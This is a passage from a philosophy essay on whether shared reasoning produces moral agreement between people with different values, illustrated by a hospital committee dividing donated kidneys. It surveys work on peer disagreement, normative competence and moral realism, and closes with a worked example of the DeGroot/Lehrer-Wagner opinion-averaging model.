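# Does reasoning together bring people with different values to agree?

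## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning together brings people with different values to agree. Some think that people who reason well and take one another seriously will tend to reach the same moral opinions. Others think that people may keep their original opinions however carefully they reason. The dispute belongs partly to ethics, the study of how people ought to act, and partly to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether anything makes them true.

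Suppose a hospital committee has ten donated kidneys to allocate. Ines, one of its members, wants eight to go to the patients who would gain the most years of life from a transplant and two to the patients who have waited longest. Omar, another member, wants three to go by years gained and seven by waiting time. They have read the same files and agree on how much longer each patient would live with a new kidney and how long each has waited, but they disagree about how much each of those facts should count. Since the two numbers always add up to ten, the first is enough to describe each position, so Ines's position is eight and Omar's is three.

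### Kinds of agreement

Suppose that after a month of meetings the minutes record a unanimous vote for six. Ines and Omar may each have come to judge that six is the right number, which would be a consensus. Or Ines may still think eight is right and Omar may still think three is, and both voted for six because a deadlock would waste the organs. That would be a compromise, a settlement the parties accept while their views of what is right still differ. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, describe compromise in disputes over land, where environmental groups may sign up to "responsible development" because they expect the irresponsible kind otherwise, even though it is still not their first choice.

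Omar may instead have moved because the chair, who decides whether he keeps his seat on the committee, made it plain that three was an embarrassing number. That would be conformity, because the change came from social pressure or reward and no reason bearing on the kidneys had any part in it. Omar might still sincerely believe in six by the end.

Convergence is a looser term than any of these. It means only that views have moved closer together, for whatever reason and whether or not they end up the same. If Ines drops to seven and Omar rises to four, the gap between them shrinks from five kidneys to three, so they have converged without reaching consensus. People can also compromise without their views converging.

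A group can also come to agree without meeting in the middle. Dryzek and Niemeyer report on a citizens' jury of twelve that considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in the far north of Australia. The five options ranged from sealing the road to closing it, and at the outset none was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end seven jurors favoured closure, which lay at one extreme. Agreement of this kind is a matter of degree, since it can grow without becoming unanimous.

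It can also be hard to tell reasons from pressure. In *Reasonable Disagreement*, McMahon points out that people who disagree often act on their own views where they can, which changes the social conditions in which everyone else thinks. Others may then find that their old judgements no longer make sense. McMahon holds that something other than the better argument has settled the matter in such a case, but denies that the change is *merely* caused, since people altered their concepts as competent reasoners responding to a new situation. If every neighbouring hospital switched to years of life, and patients stopped thinking of the list as a queue in which anyone had a turn, Omar might come to agree with them, and it would be hard to say whether Omar had been persuaded or worn down.

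So far, agreement has meant agreement about what to do. People can agree on that without agreeing on why, and the Bloomfield Track is an example. Dryzek and Niemeyer sort the parties into three groups by what they valued, what they believed about the road, and what they wanted done with it.

| Group | What matters most | Belief about the road | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The community's needs | It benefits the community | Keep it |
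| Preservationists | The environment | It harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community counts too | It benefits the environment | Keep it |

The Optimists held their belief because they thought tourists would spread concern for the rainforest. They voted with the Pragmatists against the Preservationists, although they largely shared the Preservationists' priorities and did not share the Pragmatists'. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, a paper written in 1995, the legal scholar Sunstein (2017) uses the title phrase for agreement on a result without agreement on fundamental principle. He argues that well-functioning legal systems often rely on such agreement. When the parties to a legal controversy disagree about an abstraction, they look for agreement on something more particular.

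A good study of tourism and rainforest might have brought the Preservationists and the Optimists together, because they disagreed largely about the road's effects. Ines and Omar already agree about the effects in the kidney case, so no further study of kidney patients would bring them together. Real moral disputes are seldom about values alone. People who argue about the death penalty, for example, often hold different beliefs about what it does to the crime rate. The kidney case leaves out that sort of difference to isolate the difference in values.

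People who agree in their judgments can still want different things. Ines could come to judge that Omar's three is the right number and still want eight, because a patient she has looked after for years would do well under her old rule. People can also be in conflict because they want the same thing. Two patients who each want the next kidney share a desire in one sense, but only one of them can receive it.

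The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) explains that philosophers dispute how far judging differs from wanting. Cognitivists hold that a moral judgement is a belief, which can be true or false. On their view, Ines and Omar contradict each other much like two people who disagree about the age of the Earth. Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs, and many of them hold that judging something wrong is having an attitude to it, such as disliking it or wanting it not to happen. On that account, a moral disagreement can be a conflict between desires that cannot all be satisfied, and ending it would require people to change what they want.

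### Real people and idealised ones

Whether Ines and Omar *will* agree does not settle whether they *would* agree in idealised conditions, where people have all the relevant facts, make no errors of reasoning and are under no pressure. Real people may stay divided because one of them is tired or has a relative on the list. They may also agree for reasons that would be absent in better conditions, as Omar does if he gives in to pressure from the chair.

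Philosophers have several names for a disagreement that would outlast the removal of such faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry uses "radical" for moral disagreements that would persist in the most favourable circumstances human inquirers could hope for. Davis, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, uses "deep" for those that would remain if everyone had all the relevant information and nobody made a mistake. McMahon uses a slightly weaker term, "reasonable disagreement", for disagreement that survives a group's best efforts with the considerations *available to it*, however openly and however long its members talk. Such disagreement can stop being reasonable when somebody finds a new consideration that leads every competent reasoner to one conclusion. Ines and Omar might therefore disagree reasonably this year, in McMahon's sense, without disagreeing deeply in Davis's.

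The idealised conditions are hard to specify. Everyone counts ignorance of the facts as a fault, but philosophers disagree about emotion. Many think it distorts moral judgement, while others think it helps people notice what matters. Some would also count a failure to reflect systematically on one's principles as a fault, and they then have to say what counts as reflecting competently. Until philosophers settle such points, any confident estimate of how much actual disagreement is radical may be premature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The same applies to any confident forecast of agreement under ideal conditions, because it depends on the same list of faults.

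Claims about agreement also differ in strength. McMahon describes a tendency, writing that in many contexts one can *expect* competent reasoning within a group to bring opinions together, because an honest exchange of arguments weeds out mistakes. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas comes nearer to a guarantee with the idea that people who talk in order to reach an understanding assume that they can reach it, provided the discussion is open enough and goes on long enough. A single pair of flawless reasoners who never agreed would refute a guarantee but not a tendency, which means only that agreement happens more often, or goes further, than it would have without the discussion. If Ines and Omar move from eight and three to seven and four and then stop, their remaining disagreement is consistent with a tendency.

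### Reasons, and the ability to respond to them

All of this depends on the notion of a reason. A *normative* reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, a consideration that counts in favour of something. There are normative reasons for beliefs, desires and feelings as well as for actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) contrasts a normative reason with a *motivating* reason, the one for which somebody actually acts. In its example, a finance minister brings in a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. If the minister brings it in because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, that is her motivating reason, but it does not support the policy. The same contrast separates the innocent versions of the committee's vote from the one in which Omar gave way to the chair.

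Most reasons count in favor of an action without settling whether to do it. One patient would gain eighteen more years from a transplant, which is a reason to give her the kidney. Another patient has waited six years, which is a reason to give it to him. Both are good reasons, and Ines and Omar don't dispute either. On the usual picture, the committee ought to do what the weightier reasons support, and it may choose either patient if neither side outweighs the other. But weight is a metaphor, and philosophers have argued that reasons do not simply add up, that their force varies with context, and that some of them may not be comparable. Ines and Omar disagree about how the two reasons compare, which the metaphor does not explain.

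Philosophers also disagree about where reasons come from, which affects how much we can hope for from a shared discussion. On a simple desire-based account, a fact is a reason for someone to act when it helps explain how acting would get them something they want. The fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go, because Ronnie wants to dance, but it is not a reason for someone who hates dancing. Value-based accounts instead tie reasons to what is good. If the desire-based account is right, Ines and Omar might each see their own reasons perfectly and still have different ones.

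Normative competence is the ability to recognise and respond to reasons for believing, wanting or doing something. The term comes from work on moral and criminal responsibility. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, divide the ability into cognitive and volitional capacities, which they treat as equally important. Roughly, a person must be able to see what the reasons are and to govern their conduct by them. A committee member who saw that the waiting list mattered, but could never bring himself to vote against his own department, would have the cognitive capacity but lack the volitional one.

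The philosopher Susan Wolf invented a character, JoJo, who lacks the cognitive half. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells the story, JoJo is the son of an evil dictator and grows up to be the same sort of sadistic tyrant. He is glad to be what he is and wants to be moved by the desires that move him, but his upbringing has left him unable to appreciate that what he does is wrong. Wolf argues that it may be unfair to blame him. The case also matters for the question of agreement, because JoJo would approve of torture whatever the arguments against it, so his approval gives nobody any reason to think better of it.

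Omar is not like that. If the years-of-life rule saved twenty years per patient rather than two, he would presumably want more than three kidneys to be allocated by it. His answer depends on the considerations, even if Ines thinks it depends on them too weakly. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who give the best-known account of responsibility of this type, look for an understandable pattern in the reasons a person accepts, in which someone who accepts one reason as sufficient also accepts a stronger one. They do not require the person to recognise every sufficient reason. Someone can be competent in this sense and still make mistakes or occasionally reason badly. Competence also doesn't make someone a *peer*, a person you judge as likely as yourself to be right on the question in dispute. Ines can think Omar perfectly competent and still trust her own judgement more.

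### What hangs on the answer

Philosophers care about this question largely because of what it may show about moral truth. Many have used lasting disagreement to argue against *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. Some realists have used actual or expected agreement to argue for it.

The modern argument from disagreement goes back to J. L. Mackie, who in 1977 pointed to the variation in moral codes between societies, between periods, and between groups within one society. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, sets out the version philosophers discuss most. Its first premise is that moral disagreement is deep and widespread. Its second is that the best explanation for this is that moral opinions reflect cultures and ways of life, rather than tracking an independent moral reality with varying success. The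 conclusion is that moral opinions do not track such a reality. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, and even if we grant it, the argument shows less than many people suppose. Mackie's own example was that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. That could be true whether or not there are moral facts, so the argument removes a possible support for realism without showing that realism is false.

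A more direct version adds a premise about access. David Wiggins wrote that a truth will "under favourable circumstances command convergence". If moral truths are like that, and people in favourable circumstances still disagree, then either there are no such truths or nobody can know them. The argument therefore depends heavily on what would happen in idealised conditions. Realists can reply that few actual disputes take place in such conditions, and Derek Parfit added that people have pursued non-religious moral reasoning for a rather short time. Realists can also point to questions that were once bitterly contested and no longer are, usually slavery, although an explanation of the differences between moral codes that doesn't rely on moral facts might explain this agreement too. Enoch, a realist, examines every version of the argument he knows of and concludes that disagreement by itself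 carries almost no weight against realism.

The answer depends largely on what people like Ines and Omar have grounds to expect of each other, which is disputed. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe a "conversational stance", in which we treat someone as a competent partner whose disagreement calls for an explanation. They hold that this stance pushes both sides toward agreement. A mathematical model shows how people who give weight to one another's opinions can arrive at a single number. Both accounts require that Ines can think Omar wrong and still consider him competent. People who grant each other's competence can still dispute whether reasons settle the matter. Some philosophers hold that fully rational people would agree, while others hold that Ines and Omar could reason with great care from different starting points and remain divided. Others doubt that there is one answer to find,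 either because the available reasons support eight and three equally well (underdetermination) or because no fact makes any number correct (moral indeterminacy). If Ines and Omar do draw closer, finding out what moved them requires observing groups that actually deliberate, whether of people or, more recently, of AI systems.

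## The argument from treating others as competent judges of reasons

Before the committee allocates ten kidneys, it must check that all ten are usable. Ines reads a biopsy report and says one kidney is too scarred to transplant. Omar reads the same report and says the kidney is fine. They reread the report together, and both expect that one of them will soon admit to having misread it. In *Freedom in Belief and Desire* (1996), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith ask what two people must assume about each other for this to make sense. They think people make the same assumptions when they argue about what to want.

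### The conversational stance

Ines and Omar assume that they are addressing the same question. If Ines means that the kidney is too scarred for a child, and Omar means that it is good enough for a man of seventy, they do not disagree. They also assume that each of them is a competent judge. Omar's opinion that the kidney is fine is some evidence that it is, and Ines would have no reason to ask him if she thought he was guessing. Finally, they assume that when they disagree, they can usually find out who is wrong by reviewing the evidence available to both.

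Assuming all this about people involves a view of their abilities. Pettit and Smith give three conditions for treating someone as a partner in conversation: there are norms for what one ought to believe given the evidence, she can recognise what those norms require, and she can respond by believing accordingly. Someone may accept all the statistics on air safety and agree that they ought to convince her, yet still believe that her plane will crash. She recognises the norms but cannot respond to them on this subject. Normative competence, here applied to belief, is the ability both to recognise norms and to respond to them.

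These conditions create pressure toward agreement. If the evidence supports one answer, and Ines and Omar both have that evidence, see what it supports and believe accordingly, they will give the same answer. They have given different answers, so at least one of those suppositions is false. Ines cannot assume before checking that the fault is Omar's, because she has granted that he can read a biopsy report too. She can think she is the better reader and still have a reason to check her own reading. If she finds a mistake in it, she will correct it, as someone who responds to norms does. She would then be changing her mind because of reasons, not out of conformity.

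None of this guarantees agreement, since competent people still make mistakes and someone who takes this stance assumes only that a review *usually* shows who is wrong. But the stance does lead Ines to expect agreement, so when Omar's answer is not what she expected, she has something to explain.

### From beliefs to desires

People also argue about what to want and what to do. They ask for advice, tell each other a plan is crazy, and sometimes admit they wanted the wrong thing. Pettit and Smith hold that anyone who joins in such talk makes the same three assumptions about desire as about belief: there are norms for what one ought to desire, the other person can recognise them, and she can bring her desires into line with them. The third assumption is more demanding for desire than for belief, since a smoker may see that she ought not to want a cigarette and want one anyway. On their account,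 a person is free in what she wants to the extent that she has this ability, so a smoker who could have resisted is free even if she lights up.

It is less obvious that people share norms for desire than that they share norms for belief. Pettit (2021) defends the norms for desire more fully in *A Conversive Theory of Respect*. He calls the properties that move people to prefer one thing to another *desiderata*, and he thinks human nature is uniform enough for people to share many of them, such as security, honesty and esteem. His evidence for shared standards is the way we treat people who violate them. If someone insists that an elderly aunt is a communist but can offer no evidence, we begin to doubt that any evidence could change his mind. We react similarly to someone who wants a saucer of mud but can name nothing desirable about the mud or what he would do with it. Pettit calls such people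 "unconversable".

The saucer of mud shows that we hold desires to a standard, but only a low one. Omar's desire to allocate seven kidneys by waiting time easily meets it, since some patients have waited six years. Ines and Omar even share the same desiderata and differ only in the weight they give them, so the uniformity Pettit describes could be complete and still leave them at eight and three. Pettit also points out that a person who likes wine and a person who likes beer both prefer the drink that suits their palate, but they can have that in common without agreeing on a drink. For the argument to work, there must be norms that bear on how Ines and Omar weigh the two considerations, and the examples do not establish any. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith had already argued for a much stronger claim, that fully rational people would all end up with the same desires about what to do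 in any given circumstances.

### When reviewing the evidence does not settle the matter

Suppose Ines and Omar go through the files again, and Ines still says eight and Omar still says three. Pettit and Smith point out that neither has to dismiss the other as incompetent yet. Ines and Omar can explain the dispute in several ways that leave both of them competent.

One possibility is that Omar and Ines have unequal evidence after all. They have read the same files, but Omar may have spent ten years on a dialysis ward, where patients typically come in three times a week and sit attached to a machine for about four hours. He may know something about waiting that the "years on list" column does not convey. Ines may have run the follow-up clinic and seen what people do with eighteen extra years. If so, they can address the difference by telling each other what they saw or visiting each other's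 patients.

Another explanation is that the evidence is too weak to determine one answer. Perhaps every consideration for or against eight is matched by one for or against three. (Whether reasons are ever balanced like this, and whether there would still be a correct answer if they were, are separate questions.) Ines and Omar could then think each other perfectly competent and stop arguing, but neither could still hold that the reasons favour one of these numbers over the other, and if they settled on six, it would be because they needed a number.

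Or one of them may have had a local lapse. Omar may have been thinking of one man who had waited nine years, and judged the whole list by his case. Ines may have come to the first meeting at the end of a night shift, picked eight, and defended it ever since out of habit. It matters that the lapse is local, because if Ines explains Omar's answer by saying that he has never been able to reason well about fairness, she has stopped treating him as an authority on the subject, and his disagreement no longer needs explaining.

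Ines can easily accuse Omar of inattention, but he can just as easily accuse her, so she needs some sign of a lapse other than the number he arrived at. A lapse also becomes a less likely explanation as the discussion goes on. It is much harder to believe that somebody overlooked something after a month in which both have restated and answered each other's arguments than after one meeting. So the pressure to agree does not simply build up with time. If careful review turns up no mistake and no missing evidence, the parties have increasing reason to think that the evidence does not settle the question for both of them. Pettit and Smith's list covers the case in which the evidence is weak, but it has no obvious place for two people who respond flawlessly to the same evidence from different starting points and both find it strong.

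### Gibbard's argument from self-trust

Allan Gibbard reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Gibbard, a non-cognitivist, holds that to call an act or a feeling rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it, and he thinks that people come to accept norms largely by talking. Morris (2010), in *On the Importance of Conversation*, quotes his remark that in talk we work out "how to live" as well as what to believe. Gibbard's later lectures give a small example. You take a piece of cake I was hoping to have, and I feel a flash of resentment. Then I reflect that you had as much right to it as I did, and the resentment may subside. If it doesn't, and I complain, the others at the table may correct me. Gibbard (2006), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, speculates that natural selection favoured people whose feelings responded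 to discussion, because unchecked resentment could do them serious harm.

His argument that we should give weight to other people's normative judgements starts from the trust we place in our own. If Ines gave her own judgement no weight, she could not conclude anything about what to do, or even that she ought to distrust herself. But other people shaped her judgement. Her parents taught her to take turns, her teachers taught her to count lives saved, and the standards by which she now criticises them came from somebody too. If other people's acceptance of a norm had never in itself been a reason for her to accept it, she would have to regard the process that gave her much of what she now relies on as worthless. So she must think it has sometimes been a reason. It would be odd if that had stopped being true when she grew up, so she should also give some weight to the judgements of people who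 talk to her now, though perhaps only a little.

Gibbard distinguishes three kinds of influence. Omar might ask Ines whether she would let a new arrival jump the queue for a school place, and she might notice that her own principles forbid it. Gibbard calls this Socratic influence, since Omar has only helped her to see what she already thought. She might also defer to Omar about dialysis because by her own standards he is well placed to know. Gibbard calls this contextual authority, and it still rests on norms that she accepts. He argues for a third kind, which he calls fundamental authority. If a sensible person weighs waiting time heavily, that is itself a small reason for Ines to do so, even if nothing in her present norms tells her to.

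Similar arguments appear in the theory of knowledge, where critics have attacked them. Richard Foley holds that people who trust their own faculties without proof that they are reliable are under rational pressure to extend similar trust to others, and Linda Zagzebski holds that consistency requires it. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, denies that there is any such general demand. She grants that we can't prove our own faculties reliable without using them, but thinks we may rely on them anyway because we couldn't believe anything otherwise. That justification does not extend to strangers, whom we can decline to believe. In her view, we trust other people because experience has taught us which of them are reliable about what, and how they compare with us is largely irrelevant.

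Fricker's objection is weaker against Gibbard than against Zagzebski, because Gibbard's argument depends on a claim about where our judgement comes from, and doesn't require everyone's faculties to deserve trust simply because ours do. It still raises a difficulty for Gibbard, because Ines can learn from experience whether Omar is reliable about biopsies, by seeing whether kidneys work or fail, but no operation will show her whether eight was the right number.

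The argument starts from trust in one's own judgement, which can also be doubted. Gibbard opens his lectures with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that most moral judgements are quick emotional reactions and that people then reason like lawyers to support a verdict they have already reached. Haidt allows that reasoning can work when people have time, want to be accurate and have no earlier judgement to defend. Ines has plenty of time, and we can suppose she wants to be accurate, but she has been defending eight for a month. If Haidt is right, she should trust her own judgement less, so the argument gives her less reason to trust Omar's. She also has less reason to prefer eight to three.

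Some philosophers think that people ought to work out moral questions for themselves, and that the word of others counts for less in morality than in medicine or history. Jones and Schroeter (2014) reply that people can properly learn what reasons they have from what others tell them. They argue that forbidding this, combined with too much trust in oneself, puts effective deliberation at risk. If Ines accepts nothing from Omar until she has reconstructed it from her own principles, he can influence her only where her principles already support his view.

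### Communities that withhold authority

Gibbard argues only that others' judgments deserve some weight. That weight may be small, other considerations can outweigh it, and a good account of why someone judges badly can cancel it. He describes a young woman with anorexia who would sooner starve to death than have a figure plump enough to sustain life. She knows all the facts, and her views contain no inconsistency that would lead her to change her mind. Most people who hear of her think that something has gone wrong with her as a judge of how to live, and they do not become even slightly more inclined to think that starvation makes sense.

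Whole groups can take this attitude to each other. Gibbard writes of *communities of judgement*, whose members grant one another authority about norms and withhold it from outsiders. A religious order or a profession might do this. Members can acknowledge that outsiders are coherent and well informed, and still hold that they lack some training or experience that good judgement requires. In doing so, members cut themselves off from correction, and they have to find terms on which to live with people they can no longer expect to persuade. But Gibbard does not think this is always irrational, because members can acknowledge their debt to the people who formed them, who were mostly insiders.

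If Ines came to the committee from health economics and Omar from a patients' association, each could treat the other this way. She would think he had never learned to account for patients he doesn't meet, and he would think she had never spent time with patients. Neither would then have much reason to move toward the other's view. Foley's version of the argument has the same limit, and it is also most severe where values differ most. If I trust you because your faculties resemble mine, each disagreement between us is some evidence that they don't.

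### What sort of agreement to expect

In his later work Gibbard compares normative judgements to plans. To think that I ought to help someone is, roughly, to plan to help in that situation, and to think an act morally wrong is to think that it warrants resentment from others and guilt in the person who did it. Since people are free to make different plans, it can seem surprising that they agree about morality at all. In *Convergence in Plan*, Mark Schroeder (2018) asks what could lead people who think in plans to adopt the same ones, and sorts the possible explanations by how powerful they are, using octane grades as a metaphor.

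High-octane explanations cover claims that every rational thinker is committed to accepting, or at least to not denying, just by understanding the words. Gibbard thinks one such claim is that two situations cannot differ in what is right unless they differ in some natural fact. If he is correct, Ines and Omar must both treat two patients alike when the patients and their circumstances are the same in every way. They would agree on this, but it doesn't help with patients who differ.

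Low-octane explanations appeal to biology, upbringing, films or ignorance of other ways of life. Schroeder gives two examples of opinions that have been very widespread: that it is wrong to torture people for fun, and that we owe less to people far away than to our neighbours. Evolution may help to explain both, because cooperating with neighbours was useful in small groups of hunter-gatherers and helping distant strangers was not. But Schroeder thinks the first opinion is almost certainly true and the second almost certainly false. An explanation of this kind identifies what caused people to agree, but doesn't give anyone a reason to agree with them.

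This is a problem for Gibbard's argument about authority. Ines's upbringing shaped her judgement, which is the sort of fact used in low-octane explanations, and for most of history an upbringing would have taught her that distance matters. If she reasons from "other people formed my judgement, and I trust it" to "other people deserve some trust", she should remember that they may have passed on their mistakes too. She can still give their opinions some weight, but ten people who learned the same rule from the same teacher should count for much less than ten who arrived at it separately.

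Schroeder looks for explanations between these extremes, which would justify an agreement without making it true by definition. He uses noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) to show how they might work. Anyone who wants not to lose can see that some ways of playing are worse than others, whatever else they want, so people settle on much the same strategies. Schroeder thinks that language is similar. Someone could plan to use the word "steal" to mean *give a gift*, but if she wants English speakers to understand her, she will soon see that the plan is hopeless. People share the aim of communicating, and nearly all possible plans about meaning would defeat it.

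The same test gives a modest result for the kidneys. Suppose Ines and Omar both want patients to gain years and long waits to count. A plan that leaves two kidneys unused serves those aims less well than some plan that uses all ten, so both can see that it is bad. Choosing between eight and three is different, because moving a kidney from one rule to the other serves one aim at the expense of the other. None of the eleven ways of dividing the ten kidneys is worse than another on both counts. The shared aims keep Ines and Omar from wasting organs but don't resolve their disagreement about how to divide them. On a view like Gibbard's, then, people should agree widely about what words mean and about plans that defeat everyone's purposes, but much less about how to trade one good thing for another.

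### Whether conversation is evidence of competence

Both arguments work only if Ines is right to give Omar's judgement some weight. Pettit and Smith show that she assumes he is competent whenever she argues with him in earnest, but her assuming it is not evidence that he is. This holds even if nobody can live without talking to others, and so nobody can avoid assuming that others are competent. A father who asks his six-month-old daughter whether she agrees that it's a lovely morning speaks to her as if she were competent, but this doesn't make her competent. And even if Ines has to treat *some* people as competent about *some* things, she does not have to treat Omar as competent about the value of waiting time.

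Pettit gives a different reason for the assumption. He thinks we owe it to people we know little about to begin by supposing that they are adult and able-minded. Treating someone as beneath argument, or beneath blame, demotes them to second-class status. This seems right, and it would be a reason for Ines to hear Omar out even if she suspected that he was a poor judge. But it is a moral reason and gives her no information about how likely he is to be correct, just as a court's presumption of innocence is not evidence that the defendant is innocent.

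Ines can find evidence of Omar's competence in how their conversation goes. Suppose he answers the objection she made rather than an easier one, concedes that waiting time should count for less when a patient joined the list early through luck, and changes his number when she changes the figures. She can check all this without assuming that eight is right. These checks show that he follows arguments and that his opinion depends on the considerations, but not that he gives the considerations the right weight. Someone with monstrous values could pass them too. JoJo, the dictator's son who sees nothing wrong with torture, might be consistent, well informed and quick to spot a bad inference. Ines has to use a moral opinion of her own to rule him out as a judge of how to treat prisoners. A test of competence therefore needs some values to exclude people like JoJo, but if it uses the values in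 dispute, it assumes an answer to the dispute.

### Ann and Beth

Adam Elga shows this difficulty clearly in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that we should give a peer's opinion the same weight as our own, and tries to show that we can do so without giving up every controversial opinion we hold. His rule covers advisers of any quality. Before thinking a question through, I can estimate my chance of being right if an adviser and I disagreed. If we then disagree, my confidence that I am right should equal that estimate. If I thought that each of us would be right in half of such disagreements, my confidence should fall to one half.

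Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, and they disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Elga asks whether Ann should regard Beth as a peer on that question. Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion and Beth's opinion on it, and considers how reliable Beth is likely to be. They have discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how large a part rights play in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth got most of these questions wrong. So even with abortion set aside, Ann expects that Beth will be the one who is mistaken if they disagree about it. Ann therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer, and can largely keep her opinion. Beth can reason the same way about Ann.

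Elga's case shows that the pressure to agree can be very weak, and that it gets weaker as the parties find more to disagree about. The case may seem to show more than this about Pettit and Smith, but they ask only that each party count the other as an authority worth hearing, which is much less than counting her as a peer. Suppose Ann thinks that in a dispute with Beth about abortion she herself would be right nine times in ten. She doesn't count Beth as a peer, but by Elga's rule she should be only ninety per cent confident. If she was ninety-nine per cent confident before, Beth's dissent should lower her confidence.

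Ann's method is also suspicious because it would give her full marks against anybody, however wise. Suppose she and Beth have compared their answers to a hundred moral questions and agreed on ninety. If Ann marks both of them by her own opinions, Beth scores ninety and Ann scores a hundred. Elga himself objects to people who conclude that they are better judges than their friends merely because, by their own reckoning, they won all the arguments.

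### The demand for independent assessment

David Christensen has tried to explain what is wrong with this sort of reasoning. In his best-known example, five friends split a restaurant bill, and two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and they have been equally good at this in the past. It would plainly be bad reasoning for the first to say, "The answer is $43, so my friend has made a mistake, so I needn't worry about what she thinks." In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen proposes a general principle he calls *Independence*. When I decide how much weight to give someone's opinion on a question, I should not rely on the reasoning that led me to my own opinion.

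Independence is easy to follow in the restaurant case, because the friends can set aside one sum and still judge each other by their whole history of other sums. It is much less clear what Ann has to set aside. If her opinion about abortion rests partly on her opinion about souls, then her reasoning about souls is part of the reasoning behind the disputed opinion, and she can't use it to judge Beth less reliable. The same may be true of her reasoning about terminally ill infants and about rights. Applied strictly, Independence rules out most of Ann's reasons for thinking Beth unreliable, along with most of the reasons she could have had for thinking her reliable.

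Katia Vavova argues in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014) that this means Ann need not defer. Vavova holds that Ann must defer only if she has good independent reason to think that she is mistaken, and having nothing left to go on is not such a reason. A stricter rule would make Ann defer unless she had independent reason to think herself the better judge. But that rule would rule out too many beliefs. No one can show that their faculties are reliable without relying on them, so a person who needed independent proof of reliability before believing anything would have to stop believing even that tables exist. Vavova concludes that disagreement is troubling when the parties have enough common ground to recognise each other as good judges, and becomes less troubling as the common ground shrinks.

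That result is surprising, since one might expect the deepest disagreements to be the most disturbing. If it is right, mutual respect moves people toward agreement mainly when their values are already close. Ann and Beth may have no more reason to change their views than two people who share hardly any moral concepts. Ines and Omar are better placed because they agree that both considerations count, and presumably also that a patient's income shouldn't, that nobody should buy a place on the list, and that torture is wrong. Independence requires Ines to set aside only the value in dispute, so she can use these shared views to conclude that Omar is a good judge of moral questions and that JoJo is not.

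Andreas Mogensen, in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, doubts that common ground shows people to be reliable on the question they dispute. He imagines two people whose moral opinions match exactly except on one question, where they have opposite intuitions and no further argument to offer. Their shared record on everything else may predict who is right about this question no better than a coin toss, because two people with that same excellent record have reached opposite answers. The point has some force against Ines and Omar, but less when they first disagree, because one of them may well have made an ordinary slip, and a good record is relevant to that. If they still disagree after a month and neither can find a slip, it becomes more plausible that their record is no guide to this question.

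Mogensen himself thinks we should not ask for a track record. People rely on their moral intuitions without first checking that they are reliable, and he argues that it would be arbitrary for Ines to extend that trust to an intuition because it is hers and withhold it from another because it is Omar's. He supports this by adapting Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is not what matters in survival. So, on his view, when Ines learns that something strikes Omar as true, she has as much initial reason to believe it as if it had struck her that way. Fricker would reply that trust in others needs evidence about them, and Vavova's reading of the requirement would let Ines keep her opinion until she had such evidence. They disagree with Mogensen about whether trusting oneself without evidence commits one to trusting others in the same way, or is merely unavoidable.

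Even if Mogensen is right, the result is not quite consensus. He concludes that when two basic moral intuitions conflict, and neither person has anything else to appeal to, both should suspend judgement. Ines would stop believing that the right number is eight, and Omar would stop believing that it is three, but neither would have gained a reason to believe that it is six. To settle on a number, they would need some rule for combining their opinions, such as taking an average.

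## A mathematical model in which mutual respect produces agreement

If Ines thinks Omar's judgement deserves some weight, though less than her own, she can assign a number to each and use those numbers to decide how far to move toward his opinion. The statistician Morris DeGroot (1974) described a group whose members all do this repeatedly until they agree. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner developed much the same model and made a stronger claim for it. As Kelly (2006) summarises Lehrer's position, people who share the same information and have even a little respect for one another's judgement should keep revising their opinions until they reach consensus, so they cannot rationally continue to disagree.

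### How the averaging works

Each person divides one unit of weight among everyone in the group, including herself. Suppose Ines and Omar choose these weights:

| | Weight on Ines | Weight on Omar | Opening number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8 |
| Omar | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 |

The four weights form the *weight matrix*, a square table with a row and a column for each person. No weight is negative, and each row adds up to one. The columns don't have to add up to one, and here the weights in Ines's column total 1.1 and those in Omar's total 0.9.

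Each person now replaces their number with the weighted average of everyone's numbers, using the weights in their own row. Ines moves to 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5, and Omar moves to 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0. They then repeat the step with the new numbers and the same weights.

| Round | Ines | Omar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6.05 | 5.6 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 5.915 | 5.78 | 0.135 |

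In each round, Ines moves down by 0.3 of the gap and Omar moves up by 0.4 of it, so 0.3 of the gap remains. The gap never reaches zero, but after five rounds it is about a hundredth of a kidney.

We can work out the number they approach without running the rounds. Omar goes up by four parts whenever Ines comes down by three, so four times her number plus three times his always gives the same total. At the start that total is 32 + 9 = 41. At the limit their numbers are equal, so seven times that number is 41, and the number is 41/7, or about 5.86. Ines's opening opinion counts for four sevenths of it and Omar's for three sevenths. The committee can allocate only whole kidneys, so in practice this means six.

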